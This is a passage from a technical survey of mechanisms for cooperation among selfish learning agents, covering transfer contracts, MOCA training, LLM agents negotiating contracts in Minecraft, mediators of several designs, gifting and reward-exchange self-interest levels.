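If agents 2 and 3 both accept a contract, neither gains by changing its vote. The same is true if both reject it, because the contract fails unless both accept. They could therefore reject every contract agent 1 proposes, and all three agents could keep defecting. No agent would gain by deviating alone at any point, so this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium with low welfare.

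The full proof in the appendix of Christoffersen and colleagues' paper does not exclude this equilibrium. It adds $\varepsilon$ to deal with a different problem, that an agent might reject a contract because it is indifferent. The theorem therefore needs an extra assumption for groups of three or more. One option is to assume that agents never reject a contract when accepting can help them and cannot hurt them. Another is to have them vote one after the other. If everyone else has accepted, the last voter gains $\varepsilon$ by accepting. The second-to-last voter can foresee this, so it also accepts, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier voter.

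*Contractual Chains* (2024), published in the economics journal *Econometrica*, also relies on sequence. It studies networks of players who write separate contracts with one another, and a court enforces each contract without seeing the others. The players can reach an efficient outcome if the contracts form in sequence. The paper aims only to show that an efficient equilibrium exists, whereas Christoffersen and colleagues want every equilibrium to be efficient.

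In practice, learning agents may well escape the bad equilibrium, because they try out different votes during training. If the others sometimes accept, an agent can discover that accepting increases its reward. But in a large group, it gets little evidence of this. With eight agents, seven vote. If each accepts half the time, one agent's vote matters only when the other six all accept, which happens in 1 episode out of 64.

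### Who keeps the gain

The proposer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so in theory it can hold everyone else to their outside options and keep the entire gain from cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the highest welfare is 4 and the other player's outside option is 1, its payoff when both defect. The proposer can therefore get 3 by offering a contract under which both players cooperate and the other pays it 1. This is as much as it would earn by defecting against a cooperator.

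Emergency Merge allows an even more lopsided result. Suppose that giving way saves the ambulance ten steps and delays each of seven cars by one step. The ambulance gains 1,000 in reward and the cars lose 7 in total, so welfare rises by 993. If the ambulance proposes the contract, it can transfer 1 to each car and keep the remaining 993. If one of the cars proposes it, that car can take 1,000 from the ambulance and transfer 1 to each of the other six, which leaves it 993 better off after its own delay. The second arrangement looks a lot like extortion, but welfare is the same in both.

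Other ways of bargaining would divide the gain differently. In Bachrach and colleagues' negotiation game, the agents' shares roughly matched their bargaining power. For two-player games, *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* mentions the Coco value as a fair price for negotiation. Each player starts with half of the highest welfare, and some reward then moves to whichever player has the stronger threats. The two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have equally strong threats, so each would get 2.

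*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) trained a principal, the party that offers the contracts, to take fairness into account. The principal learned to offer the same simple contract to agents of different types, which equalized their outcomes in a social dilemma without reducing efficiency. So agents can cooperate without the inequality, but one should expect it from a selfish proposer with a rich set of contracts to choose from. Adding a second proposer is not an easy fix, because efficiency is then no longer guaranteed.

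### Five games and their contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues gave their learning agents much simpler contracts than the theorem requires. They wrote the terms for each of five games and left open only one number, which sets how much reward is transferred.

| Game | What triggers a payment | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defecting | The defector pays the other players |
| Public Goods | Investing less than the maximum | The agent that underinvests pays the others |
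| Harvest | Picking an apple that has few others nearby | The picker pays the others |
| Cleanup | Removing waste from the river | The others pay the cleaner |
| Emergency Merge | The ambulance getting through ahead of the cars | The ambulance pays the cars, with more for those further behind it |

The right amount is easiest to work out in Public Goods, the same kind of common-pot game that Zhu and colleagues used. Let $n$ be the number of agents and $m$ the factor by which the pot grows. If an agent pays $\theta$ for each unit it fails to invest, then investing one more unit changes its reward by

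$$\frac{m}{n} - 1 + \theta.$$

Full investment is therefore the dominant choice when $\theta > 1 - m/n$. If the pot grows by half, so that $m = 1.5$, the threshold is 0.25 for two agents and about 0.81 for eight. An agent in a larger group gets back less of what it invests, so the charge has to be higher.

The contract in Cleanup works like a wage. An agent does better by cleaning if the wage for the waste it can remove in a given time exceeds the value of the apples it could pick in that time. As more agents move to the river, the remaining pickers have more apples to themselves, so picking becomes more attractive. A suitable wage can therefore divide the group between the two jobs without the contract assigning agents to either. Nobody cleans if the wage is too low, and too many agents clean if it is too high.

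In Harvest, a contract can protect the last few apples without stopping the rest of the harvest only if the reward an agent gives up for picking an apple depends on how many apples are nearby. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. If the contract took the same amount for every apple, an agent that considered only its next reward would pick everything when that amount was below 1 and nothing when it was above 1.

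Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, study this problem in general. They sort the possible states of the world into groups that a contract cannot tell apart. A group is incontractible if no single joint action is best in all of its states, as when a contract for Harvest ignores the number of apples. They prove that some welfare is then lost under every available contract, as long as there are states in which no welfare-maximizing outcome is an equilibrium. The proof depends almost entirely on this condition, which more or less assumes that selfish agents will fall short, so the result's practical importance depends on how often the condition holds. Huang and colleagues think it is common, because contracts can seldom cover every contingency, and they propose building agents that give some weight to the welfare of others. They also accept that the loss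 disappears if contracts can cover everything that matters, so their result is compatible with the welfare theorem.

None of the five experimental contract sets is rich enough for that theorem to apply, so the experiments test whether a single well-chosen rate suffices. A single rate can't be adjusted to each agent's outside option, which limits how much of the gain the proposer can keep. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, any charge above 1 gives each player a payoff of 2, and the proposer can't ask for more.

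### Training in two phases

In the larger games, it is difficult for agents to learn to negotiate and play at the same time by ordinary reinforcement learning on the game with its contracting stage. To vote sensibly, an agent needs to know what a contract is worth, which depends on how everyone will behave under it. But the agents can only learn how to behave under a contract by playing while it is in force. Early in training, they play badly with or without one. A contract that rewards cleaning has little value to an agent that hasn't learned to clean, and the agents giving up reward get no extra apples in return. The agents may then reject contracts that would have benefited them later. Hughes and colleagues' agents had much the same problem with action contracts backed by a penalty.

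The proposer also chooses once, at the start of a long game, and the consequences appear only over the steps that follow. It has to separate the effect of the amount it picked from everything else that happened, including changes in the other agents' policies.

Christoffersen and colleagues' solution is MOCA, short for Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, which trains the agents in two phases.

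1. The training procedure imposes a randomly chosen contract in each episode. Each agent learns a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s, \theta)$, which takes the contract as an input along with the state, and so learns how to play under many different contracts.
2. The agents then learn which contracts to propose and accept, using the policies from the first phase to play out the rest of the game.

The first phase borrows an idea from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a single policy learns to pursue different mixtures of goals depending on the weights given to them. Each contract creates a different reward function, but similar contracts require similar behaviour, so what an agent learns under one reward for cleaning is useful under a slightly higher one.

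By the second phase, the agents can play competently under a proposed contract, so they can judge its value. MOCA, like the forced contracts that Hughes and colleagues used, makes agents play under agreements before letting them choose. It suits contracts with one adjustable number, because random sampling can cover the whole range. It would work far less well with the huge contracts in the proof, because nearly all randomly chosen transfers would reward pointless behaviour.

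### Welfare with two, four and eight agents

The researchers ran the games with two, four and eight agents. They compared contracts against three alternatives: training each agent separately on its own reward, training the agents jointly on the group's total reward, and gifting, in which agents could give reward away but could not make a binding deal about what they would get in return.

Contracts generally produced higher welfare than separate training or gifting, except in two-agent Harvest and Public Goods. Two agents put less pressure on the apples than eight do, so there may have been little for a contract to improve in Harvest. The Public Goods result is more surprising because any charge above the threshold should make full investment a dominant strategy.

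The paper shows welfare in bar charts without exact values, so it is better evidence for how the methods rank than for how far apart they are. It also gives two different training lengths, 10 million steps in the main text and 5 million in a caption, which matters for reproducing the results. Eight agents is a small group compared with most real commons, and Christoffersen's 2024 MIT thesis, *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, leaves larger groups to future work.

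The comparison with gifting is a little unfair, because the researchers knew that cleaning helps the group and that picking isolated apples harms it, and they wrote the contract terms accordingly. Agents that could give gifts had to learn which behaviour was worth rewarding. The advantage of contracts in these experiments therefore comes partly from binding agreements and partly from the designers' understanding of the games.

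The main limit of the experiments is that people decided what the agents could make agreements about, and the agents learned only how much reward to transfer. A designer who also knew the right amount could impose it as a tax and skip the negotiation. The contracting stage lets selfish agents choose the amount themselves and consent to it, which would matter a great deal if the agents had different owners and nobody had the authority to tax them. The experiments don't show whether agents could identify the harmful behaviour in a new environment and write a clause about it.

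### Language models bargaining in Minecraft

Language models can write contract terms in ordinary words. In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) tried this in the video game Minecraft. They adapted Voyager, an agent that plays the game by repeatedly prompting a language model, so that two copies could negotiate a contract before playing. A judge then gave the copies feedback as they tried to improve their rewards under the contract.

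In the first game, two players called Gizmo and Glitch mine iron and diamonds, which are worth different amounts to each player. Only one has a pickaxe that can mine diamonds. Without a contract, the players mined selfishly, and some of the ore went to the player who valued it less. The researchers show two contracts that the models negotiated, and both led to the best possible welfare.

In one of these negotiations, Gizmo proposed to mine the iron, worth 48 emeralds to it, while Glitch mined the diamonds, worth 30 emeralds to Glitch. Gizmo would then pay Glitch 10 emeralds. Both models tried to reach a fair division but had trouble with the arithmetic.

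| Offer | Payment to Glitch | Gizmo ends with | Glitch ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmo's first offer | 10 | 38 | 40 |
| Glitch's reply | 14 | 34 | 44 |
| Gizmo's second offer | 9 | 39 | 39 |
| Glitch's final offer, which Gizmo accepted | 11 | 37 | 41 |

Glitch rejected the first offer because it failed to subtract the payment from Gizmo's total and so calculated that Gizmo would end up with 48. It then asked for 14, claiming that this would leave them equal. Gizmo worked out the correct amount for an equal split, but gave way when Glitch said that diamonds took more effort to mine.

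Each of the four offers totals 78, so the haggling affected only the division. The final split was nearly even, with slightly less going to the player who made the first offer, whereas in theory the proposer keeps the whole gain. One reason for the difference is that Glitch could make counteroffers. Another is that neither player calculated what it would get with no agreement, which a selfish proposer would use to decide how little to offer. This was only one negotiation, though, between two copies of the same kind of agent.

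The contract combines a payment with an assignment of a kind of ore to each player, as in an action contract. Its terms are in words, so "mine all the diamonds" can be a single clause. But a judge has to interpret the words, whereas a transfer in Christoffersen and colleagues' games follows automatically from the state and the actions.

Yocum and colleagues also built a version of Cleanup in which the players collect pieces of giant mushrooms. The mushrooms regrow only while there are fewer than 7 blocks of slime in the river. Two contracts written by the models raised welfare above the level without a contract. The one that gave each player a permanent job did better than the one that had them swap jobs regularly, because swapping lost some efficiency.

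The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary. The experiments show that language models can write workable contract terms for small two-player games, which the agents trained with MOCA never had to do. Huang and colleagues found that when more recent models write their own contracts, welfare is higher than with no contract but well below what the best possible contract would achieve.

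## Mediators that act for the agents who opt in

A transfer contract changes the rewards for agents' actions but leaves the choice of action to them, whereas a mediator chooses actions for the agents who delegate to it. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies games in which each player either plays for itself or delegates to a mediator that follows a rule fixed in advance. The mediator cannot make anyone delegate, and it has no control over players who stay out. It has influence because its actions can depend on who delegated.

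### Delegating in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The mediator from the earlier example cooperates only if both players delegate and otherwise defects. It gives each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma a third option, which is to delegate. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
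| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating earns the same as defecting if the other player cooperates or defects, and 1 more if the other player delegates. It always earns more than cooperating. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than any other action and sometimes better.

If the other player delegates with probability $r$, delegating earns exactly $r$ more than defecting. Independent learners that begin by trying every action should therefore shift towards delegating, and the incentive grows as they delegate more often. Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, because delegating gains nothing when $r = 0$, but a little experimentation is enough to move the learners away from it.

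A mediated equilibrium is a mediator's rule under which everyone delegating is a Nash equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz focused mainly on a stricter version, the strong mediated equilibrium, which must survive joint deviations as well as individual ones. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* illustrates it with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual defection there does not survive joint deviations, since both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. Mutual delegation does, because no joint change gives both players more than the 2 they each get by delegating.

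In a symmetric game, where the players are interchangeable, some mediated equilibrium achieves the highest possible welfare, $W^*$. The mediator picks a best outcome and assigns the $n$ players to its roles at random, so each expects $W^*/n$. If one player stays out, the mediator uses the others to hold that player's payoff to at most $W^*/n$. If they could not do this, then by the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games, the player would have a strategy that guarantees more than $W^*/n$. By symmetry, every player would have this strategy, and if all $n$ players used it, their payoffs would add up to more than $W^*$, which is impossible.

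Mediators can't always achieve the best outcome when players differ. In *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues studied players who each assign a job to one of several machines, which slow down as they fill up. If the jobs are the same size, a mediator can achieve the lowest possible total delay. With two jobs of different sizes and delays proportional to load, even the best mediated equilibrium can have about 1.21 times the optimal delay. If delays can rise with load in any pattern, the worst case for the best mediated equilibrium is no better than the worst case for the best ordinary Nash equilibrium.

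### Training a mediator alongside the agents

These results assume that somebody has already worked out the mediator's rule. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) has the mediator learn its rule while the agents learn. Each agent trains independently on its own reward and has one extra action, delegating to the mediator. The agents that delegate form a coalition, $C$. The mediator is a separate learner whose neural network receives an agent's observation, the agent's identity and the membership of the coalition, and chooses that agent's action.

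The simplest version, which Ivanov and colleagues call the naive mediator, maximizes the welfare of whichever agents have delegated:

$$\max \sum_{j \in C} V_j(o_j, C),$$

where $V_j(o_j, C)$ is the total reward that agent $j$ can expect, given its observation $o_j$ and the coalition. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma this is enough. Without a mediator, both agents learned to defect. With one, they delegated at least 96% of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate in 98% of cases when both had delegated and in about 1% when only one had.

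### Free-riding on a coalition

With three or more agents, some can delegate while another benefits from their cooperation without joining. Ivanov and colleagues show this in a public goods game with three agents, each with one unit to keep or contribute, and a common pot that doubles before it is shared. If $c_j$ is 1 when agent $j$ contributes and 0 otherwise, agent $i$ gains

$$r_i = \frac{2}{3}\sum_{j} c_j - c_i.$$

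Each agent gains 1 if all contribute and 0 if none do. A lone contributor loses 1/3, so the naive mediator keeps a lone delegator's unit. If two agents delegate, it contributes for both, because each then gains $4/3 - 1 = 1/3$. The third agent gains 4/3 by keeping its own unit and would gain only 1 by joining, so it stays out. Neither delegator wants to leave, since the mediator would then keep the other's unit and both would get 0. This equilibrium, with two delegators and one free-rider, yields two-thirds of the maximum welfare.

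The mediator can fix this by contributing less reliably when the coalition is incomplete. If it contributes with probability $p$ when two agents delegate, the outsider expects $4p/3$. At $p = 0.75$ this equals 1, the payoff the outsider would get by joining. The two delegators then expect 0.25 each, which is less than the 0.33 they would get if the mediator always contributed but still more than zero. A higher $p$ would give the third agent a reason to stay out, and a lower one would reduce the delegators' payoff unnecessarily.

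Ivanov and colleagues trained a second, "constrained" mediator to take these incentives into account. The table shows average rewards, scaled so that 1 is the maximum. The game multiplied contributions by 2 when there were 3 or 10 agents and by 5 when there were 25.

| Agents | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
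| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

With three agents, the naive mediator's score is close to the predicted two-thirds. The constrained mediator learned to contribute with probability 0.774 when two agents delegated, which is slightly too high. At that probability, an agent that stayed out while the other two always delegated would get 1.03. But the agents delegated only about 92% of the time, and at that rate delegating and staying out were worth almost the same.

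The naive mediator's collapse in larger groups needs a different explanation. With 10 agents, each contributed unit returns 0.2 to everyone, so a coalition gains only if it has at least six members. Six delegators and four free-riders would be an equilibrium with a score of 0.6, but independent learners would have to settle on exactly six delegators to reach it. An agent gains 0.2 by delegating when exactly five others do, and loses 0.8 when six or more do. The same figures apply with 25 agents and a multiplier of 5. Unless an agent is very often the sixth member, it learns to stay out. With three agents, the gain and loss are both 1/3.

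### The two constraints

The constrained mediator still maximizes the coalition's welfare, subject to two conditions. The incentive-compatibility constraint requires that an agent in the coalition expects at least as much as it would outside:

$$\mathbb{E}_{C \ni i}\left[V_i(o_i, C)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{C \ni i}\left[V_i(o_i, C \setminus \{i\})\right].$$

The encouragement constraint requires that an agent outside the coalition would do at least as well by joining:

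$$\mathbb{E}_{C \not\ni i}\left[V_i(o_i, C \cup \{i\})\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{C \not\ni i}\left[V_i(o_i, C)\right].$$

Both constraints are averaged over coalitions because agents decide whether to delegate before they know who else will. A mediator can always satisfy the constraints by doing whatever the agents would have done alone, but it is harder to satisfy them while raising welfare.

Ivanov and colleagues turn the constraints into adjustable weights, known as Lagrange multipliers. When the mediator chooses an action for agent $i$, it learns from the combined reward

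$$\sum_{j \in C} r_j + \lambda_i^{ic}\, r_i - \sum_{j \notin C} \lambda_j^{e}\, r_j.$$

The first weight makes the mediator care more about agent $i$ than about the rest of the coalition. The second makes it count the rewards of outsiders as a cost. After each round of training, the weights change according to

$$\log \lambda_i^{ic} \leftarrow \log \lambda_i^{ic} - \alpha\left[V_i(C) - V_i(C \setminus \{i\})\right],$$

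$$\log \lambda_j^{e} \leftarrow \log \lambda_j^{e} - \alpha\left[V_j(C \cup \{j\}) - V_j(C)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. If agent $i$ would do better outside the coalition, the first bracket is negative and its weight rises. If the agent is comfortably better off inside, the weight falls. The second weight works the same way for outsiders. To estimate what would have happened with a different coalition, the mediator has a second network that predicts every agent's value, inside the coalition or out. This network needs all the agents' observations and rewards, though only during training.

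The encouragement constraint has no effect in two-player games, where a mediator acting for only one player gains nothing by helping the other. The incentive-compatibility constraint can still matter in these games. Ivanov and colleagues added an action to the Prisoner's Dilemma that lets the second player sacrifice itself, taking 0 while the first player gets 5. The naive mediator chose the sacrifice because its total payoff of 5 exceeds the 4 from mutual cooperation, and the second player stopped delegating. The best policy for the mediator is to mix the two outcomes equally, which gives the second player an expected payoff of 1, the same as its outside option, and the first player 3.5. The constrained mediator came close, choosing cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%, for a welfare of roughly 4.35 out of a possible 4.5.

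Ivanov and colleagues call their mediator fair because every delegating agent does at least as well as it would alone. This is a weak standard, since nearly all the gain in this game goes to the first agent, much as a proposer can keep the gain from a transfer contract. A transfer contract could also reach the full welfare of 5, because the first agent could pay the second for its sacrifice. A mediator that only chooses actions cannot compensate anyone within a single round.

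Zhu and colleagues used the released code in their comparison, and the constrained mediator did worse than the naive one in their Prisoner's Dilemma. They suggest this happened because independent learning makes the value estimates inaccurate and the weights keep changing the mediator's objective during training. They were testing a rival to their own method, but the result is still worrying because the Prisoner's Dilemma is the easiest case, in which the naive mediator already satisfies both constraints.

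### How long a delegation lasts

In games with many steps, the designer must also decide how long a delegation lasts. Ivanov and colleagues call this length the commitment window, $k$. Every $k$ steps, an agent chooses whether to delegate for the next $k$ steps.

Ivanov and colleagues tested the window in a ten-turn public goods game. Each agent starts with one unit and decides every turn whether to contribute half of what it holds, and its gains carry over to the next turn. The published version of the paper includes their results for both group sizes.

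| Mediator | 3 agents, one turn | 3 agents, ten turns | 10 agents, one turn | 10 agents, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.145 | 0.963 | 0.000 | 0.788 |
| Constrained | 0.478 | 0.986 | 0.729 | 0.787 |

The three-agent game shows why longer commitment helps. If all three agents start a turn with one unit and contribute, each ends it with 1.5. An agent that stays out while the others contribute ends it with 1.67, so free-riding pays within a single turn. Over ten turns, however, three agents that always contribute end with about 58 units each, whereas a permanent free-rider ends with about 16 and its two partners with about 5. An agent that has to choose once for the whole game therefore does much better by joining the coalition than by staying out and keeping everything, so the naive mediator needs no constraints to get it to join.

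A far-sighted agent could see some of this even with one-turn delegations. By the same arithmetic, a permanent free-rider would end with nearly 20 units if it delegated only in the first turn, because its partners would have more to contribute later. The agents seem to have missed this, so a failure to learn probably explains part of the poor result with one-turn delegations. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that the constrained mediator may also have scored 0.478 because they used a single constant for each weight, or because short delegations limit what a mediator can do.

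A longer window also lets a mediator ask an agent to accept a loss now in return for a gain later. In a two-step Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the first agent −1 and the second agent 4 in the first step, then gives each agent 2 in the second step. Mutual defection always gives 0. When the agents could decide at each step, the first agent delegated only 1% of the time in the first step. When one decision covered both steps, the first agent delegated 99% of the time, because its total of −1 + 2 = 1 is better than 0. Zhu and colleagues' agents needed multi-round commitments for the same reason. The drawback is that an agent cannot leave before the window ends if the mediator performs badly.

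### Punishing and Pareto mediators

The constrained mediator discourages free-riding by withholding some cooperation. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, compared two more extreme designs. One, the punishing mediator, maximizes welfare if everyone delegates. If anyone stays out, it uses the delegators to make the outsiders as badly off as possible. On a restaurant booking platform, for example, it would send every delegating customer to the restaurant a non-delegating customer had chosen, which would spoil the evening for all of them.

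The Pareto mediator never makes a delegating agent worse off than it would have been if nobody had delegated. It works as follows.

1. Each agent submits an action and says whether it wants to delegate.
2. The mediator calculates what every agent would get if they all took the actions they submitted.
3. If at least two agents have delegated, it looks for new actions for them that leave none of them with less than this amount. The outsiders' actions stay as they are.
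4. Among these possibilities, it picks the one with the highest total for the delegators.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players delegate and submit "defect", the mediator raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2. If one submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", the mediator changes nothing, because any other outcome would give the defector less than 3. A player who delegates should therefore submit "defect", which serves as a threat that the player never has to carry out.

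McAleer and colleagues prove that delegating to the Pareto mediator is weakly dominant in any two-player game. If the other player stays out, delegating changes nothing, and if the other player also delegates, the mediator guarantees that neither ends up worse off. The result fails with three or more players because an agent may gain more from the others' cooperation by staying out than by joining. This can happen in the three-player public goods game when two agents delegate and all three would otherwise keep their units.

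| Mediator | Probability that it contributes | Each delegator gains | The outsider gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Pareto | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Constrained | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Punishing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outsider would gain 1 by joining under any of the four. The Pareto mediator therefore encourages free-riding, as the naive one does. The punishing mediator removes any reason to free-ride, but its delegators get nothing until the last agent joins. Full delegation is also rare while agents are experimenting. If each of ten agents delegates half the time, all ten delegate in about one round in a thousand.

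McAleer and colleagues' simulations support this. In games with random payoffs, the punishing mediator matched the Pareto mediator when two players had two actions each, but fell further behind as the number of players or actions increased. In a game where agents earn a reward only if they choose each other as partners, the Pareto mediator's advantage grew with group size.

The restaurant simulation is the most informative, because the mediator could be wrong about what the agents wanted. It estimated their tastes from Yelp reviews and had to place them in 300 restaurants, each with room for 1 to 10 agents. When the estimates were correct, the Pareto mediator did nearly as well as a central planner that assigned every agent to a restaurant. When the agents also had private tastes that the mediator could not see, and these outweighed the estimated ones, it did much better than the planner,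 which often sent agents to places they disliked. Agents could turn down the mediator's help when it was bad for them, so its mistakes did less damage.

In the last test, two agents played Cleanup and could delegate only on the first step, for the whole episode. They learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time, and both the average reward and the lower of the two rewards were well above those without a mediator. The agents never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator, which left the average about the same and made the lower reward worse. However, the researchers had trained the mediator's cooperative policy beforehand to maximize total reward, and this version did not check whether either agent lost out.

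### What the designs assume

The designers of all these mediators gave them a benevolent objective. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) points out that agents could bribe a mediator or misreport to it, which matters here because the constrained mediator learns from every agent's rewards. Even when mediators are honest, their objective affects who benefits. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) trained a mediator to raise the lowest agent's return instead of the total. This mediator controls only which agent moves first at each step, and it can reward an agent for acting fairly by letting that agent lead again.

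Delegation also has to be impossible to fake. In these experiments, an agent cannot claim to delegate and then defect, because the mediator takes the action itself. This is realistic for a booking platform that makes the reservations or a router that directs network traffic, but less so for agents that keep control of their own actions. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that cryptography might eventually replace the central mediator, but did not test this.

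Ivanov and colleagues wanted to study incentives separately, so they chose games whose best joint policy was already known and easy to find, and did not compare their mediator with other methods. Their results show that selfish agents will delegate to a mediator with suitable incentives, but leave open whether a mediator could work out a good plan for a complicated environment while the agents are still learning. Researchers can use language models to try richer settings. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market of 18 traders driven by language models and found that a mediator chosen by vote did best of eight arrangements.

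## How much reward must be shared or paid before cooperation is stable

Transfer contracts and mediators both need a person or learning procedure to identify the behaviour that helps the group. Sharing reward is less demanding, because an agent with a stake in the others' rewards has its own incentive to look for that behaviour. Agents can share reward by giving it away whenever they like (gifting) or by committing to fixed shares before the game starts.

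### Gifts without commitment

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved that gifts leave the equilibria of a one-shot game unchanged, at least those in which players don't randomize. Suppose each of $n$ agents chooses a gift $g_i$ along with its action, and the other agents split the gift equally. Agent $i$ then receives

$$R_i(\mathbf{a}) - g_i + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} g_j.$$

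The agents all choose at the same time, so a gift can't influence what anyone else does. It only reduces the giver's reward by $g_i$, so every agent does best to give nothing. Letting the giver pay after the others have acted wouldn't help either. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma might promise 1.5 to a partner who cooperates, but once the partner has cooperated, the player does better to keep the 1.5.

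Gifts can still affect what agents learn. In one version of Stag Hunt that Wang and colleagues studied, two hunters get 2 each, a forager always gets 1, and a lone hunter loses 6. Hunting pays only if the other player hunts with probability of at least 7/8, so learners often settle for foraging. They ended up hunting together more often when they could give gifts, which made hunting less risky early in training. But hunting together was already an equilibrium, and the gifts only helped the agents reach it. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium to reach. (Repeated games are different, because an agent can base its next move on whether it has received a gift.)

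Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested gifts in Harvest with ten agents. Each agent had a beam that removed others from the game for 25 steps and a second beam that gave a reward of 1, split among the agents in range. One rule subtracted the gift from the giver's own reward, while two others drew it from a separate budget and left the giver's reward unchanged. Agents with budgets, like agents with no gifts, stripped the orchard from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500 of training. Agents that gave from their own reward avoided this collapse.

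This result is weaker evidence for generosity than it seems. Early in training, the agents often acted at random, so they gave gifts by accident and lost reward whenever another agent was in range. Lupu and Precup think the agents learned to avoid this loss by removing whoever was in front of them. They became accurate with the first beam sooner, and later used it to limit the number of harvesters. Gifts fell towards zero under all three rules. When Lupu and Precup disabled both beams, every group eventually overharvested, although the agents whose gifts had come out of their own reward took longer to do so.

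### Committing to shares in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, studied reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the other $n-1$ agents. If the game pays agent $i$ a reward of $r_i$, it ends up with

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

The self-interest level is the largest share $s$ of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperating is still in every agent's interest, whatever the others do. If the level is high, agents need to share only a little of their rewards.

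In the running example, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. After the exchange, cooperating therefore changes a player's reward by

$$-s + 2(1-s) = 2 - 3s.$$

This is positive if $s$ is below 2/3 and zero at 2/3, so each player can keep up to two-thirds of its reward and give the rest to the other player.

The calculation is similar for a public goods game in which the common pot returns 1.2 for each unit invested, split among $N$ players. Investing one unit changes the investor's own reward by $1.2/N - 1$ and gives each of the others $1.2/N$. After the exchange, the investor's reward changes by

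$$s\left(\frac{1.2}{N} - 1\right) + (1-s)\frac{1.2}{N} = \frac{1.2}{N} - s.$$

Each player can therefore keep at most $1.2/N$ of its reward.

| Players | Each can keep at most | Each would keep in an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 30% | 25% |
| 8 | 15% | 12.5% |

The last column gives a lower limit on the self-interest level in any social dilemma of this kind. If every agent keeps $1/N$ of its reward and gives $1/N$ to each of the others, all agents receive the same fraction of the total, so each does best by maximizing that total. With eight players, this equal split means giving away 87.5% of one's rewards. Players in this public goods game must give away almost as much, 85%, because an investment benefits the group barely more than it costs.

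A transfer contract could produce the same incentive with a charge of 0.85 for each unit not invested, but only if somebody can observe who invested. Reward exchange requires only that the agents' rewards can be measured and transferred.

### Sharing with the agents who matter

An equal exchange can be wasteful because it gives every agent a stake in every other agent, including those whose rewards it can't affect. Willis and colleagues define a second measure, the general self-interest level, in which each agent can give a different share to each of the others. They look for the arrangement that makes cooperation worthwhile for everyone and lets the agent that keeps the least of its own reward keep as much as possible. They call the original measure, with equal shares, the symmetrical level.

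Suppose the players sit in a ring, and each one loses 1 by cooperating and gives 2 to a single neighbour. That neighbour can make cooperation worthwhile by giving up a third of its reward, as in the two-player game, and nobody else has to contribute, however large the ring is. If the benefit of 2 is instead spread evenly over all the other players, choosing who receives each share doesn't help. Every player then needs the same total share of the others' rewards, so giving one player more leaves another with less.

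| Who benefits from a player's cooperation | Measure | 3 players | 8 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | Symmetrical | 1/2 | 2/9 |
| One neighbour | General | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| All other players equally | Symmetrical | 1/2 | 2/9 |
| All other players equally | General | 1/2 | 2/9 |

Willis and colleagues also studied a ring where every player affects every other, but the effect halves with each step of distance. With the same ratio of cost to benefit, the general level falls as the ring grows but levels off at 1/3, and players then need to share only with their two nearest neighbours. If one central player deals separately with all the others, the general level keeps falling as the group grows, because the central player has to give each of them a reason to cooperate. A larger group therefore doesn't make a dilemma harder if each agent's cooperation mainly benefits a fixed number of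 others, who can reward it.

The general level is slow to calculate for games without such a simple structure, because the researchers' program checks every combination of actions. It took 86 seconds with 17 players, and each additional player roughly tripled the time. At that rate, 30 players would take about four years.

### Estimating the level in Harvest and Cleanup

A Markov game has far too many policies to compare them all, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, by the same four researchers, estimates the symmetrical self-interest level by training agents.

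1. Training begins with one agent, and the researchers add the others one at a time. Each agent keeps all of its own reward, so the group learns to play the game selfishly.
2. The researchers then introduce reward exchange and lower $s$ in stages, training the same agents further at each stage.
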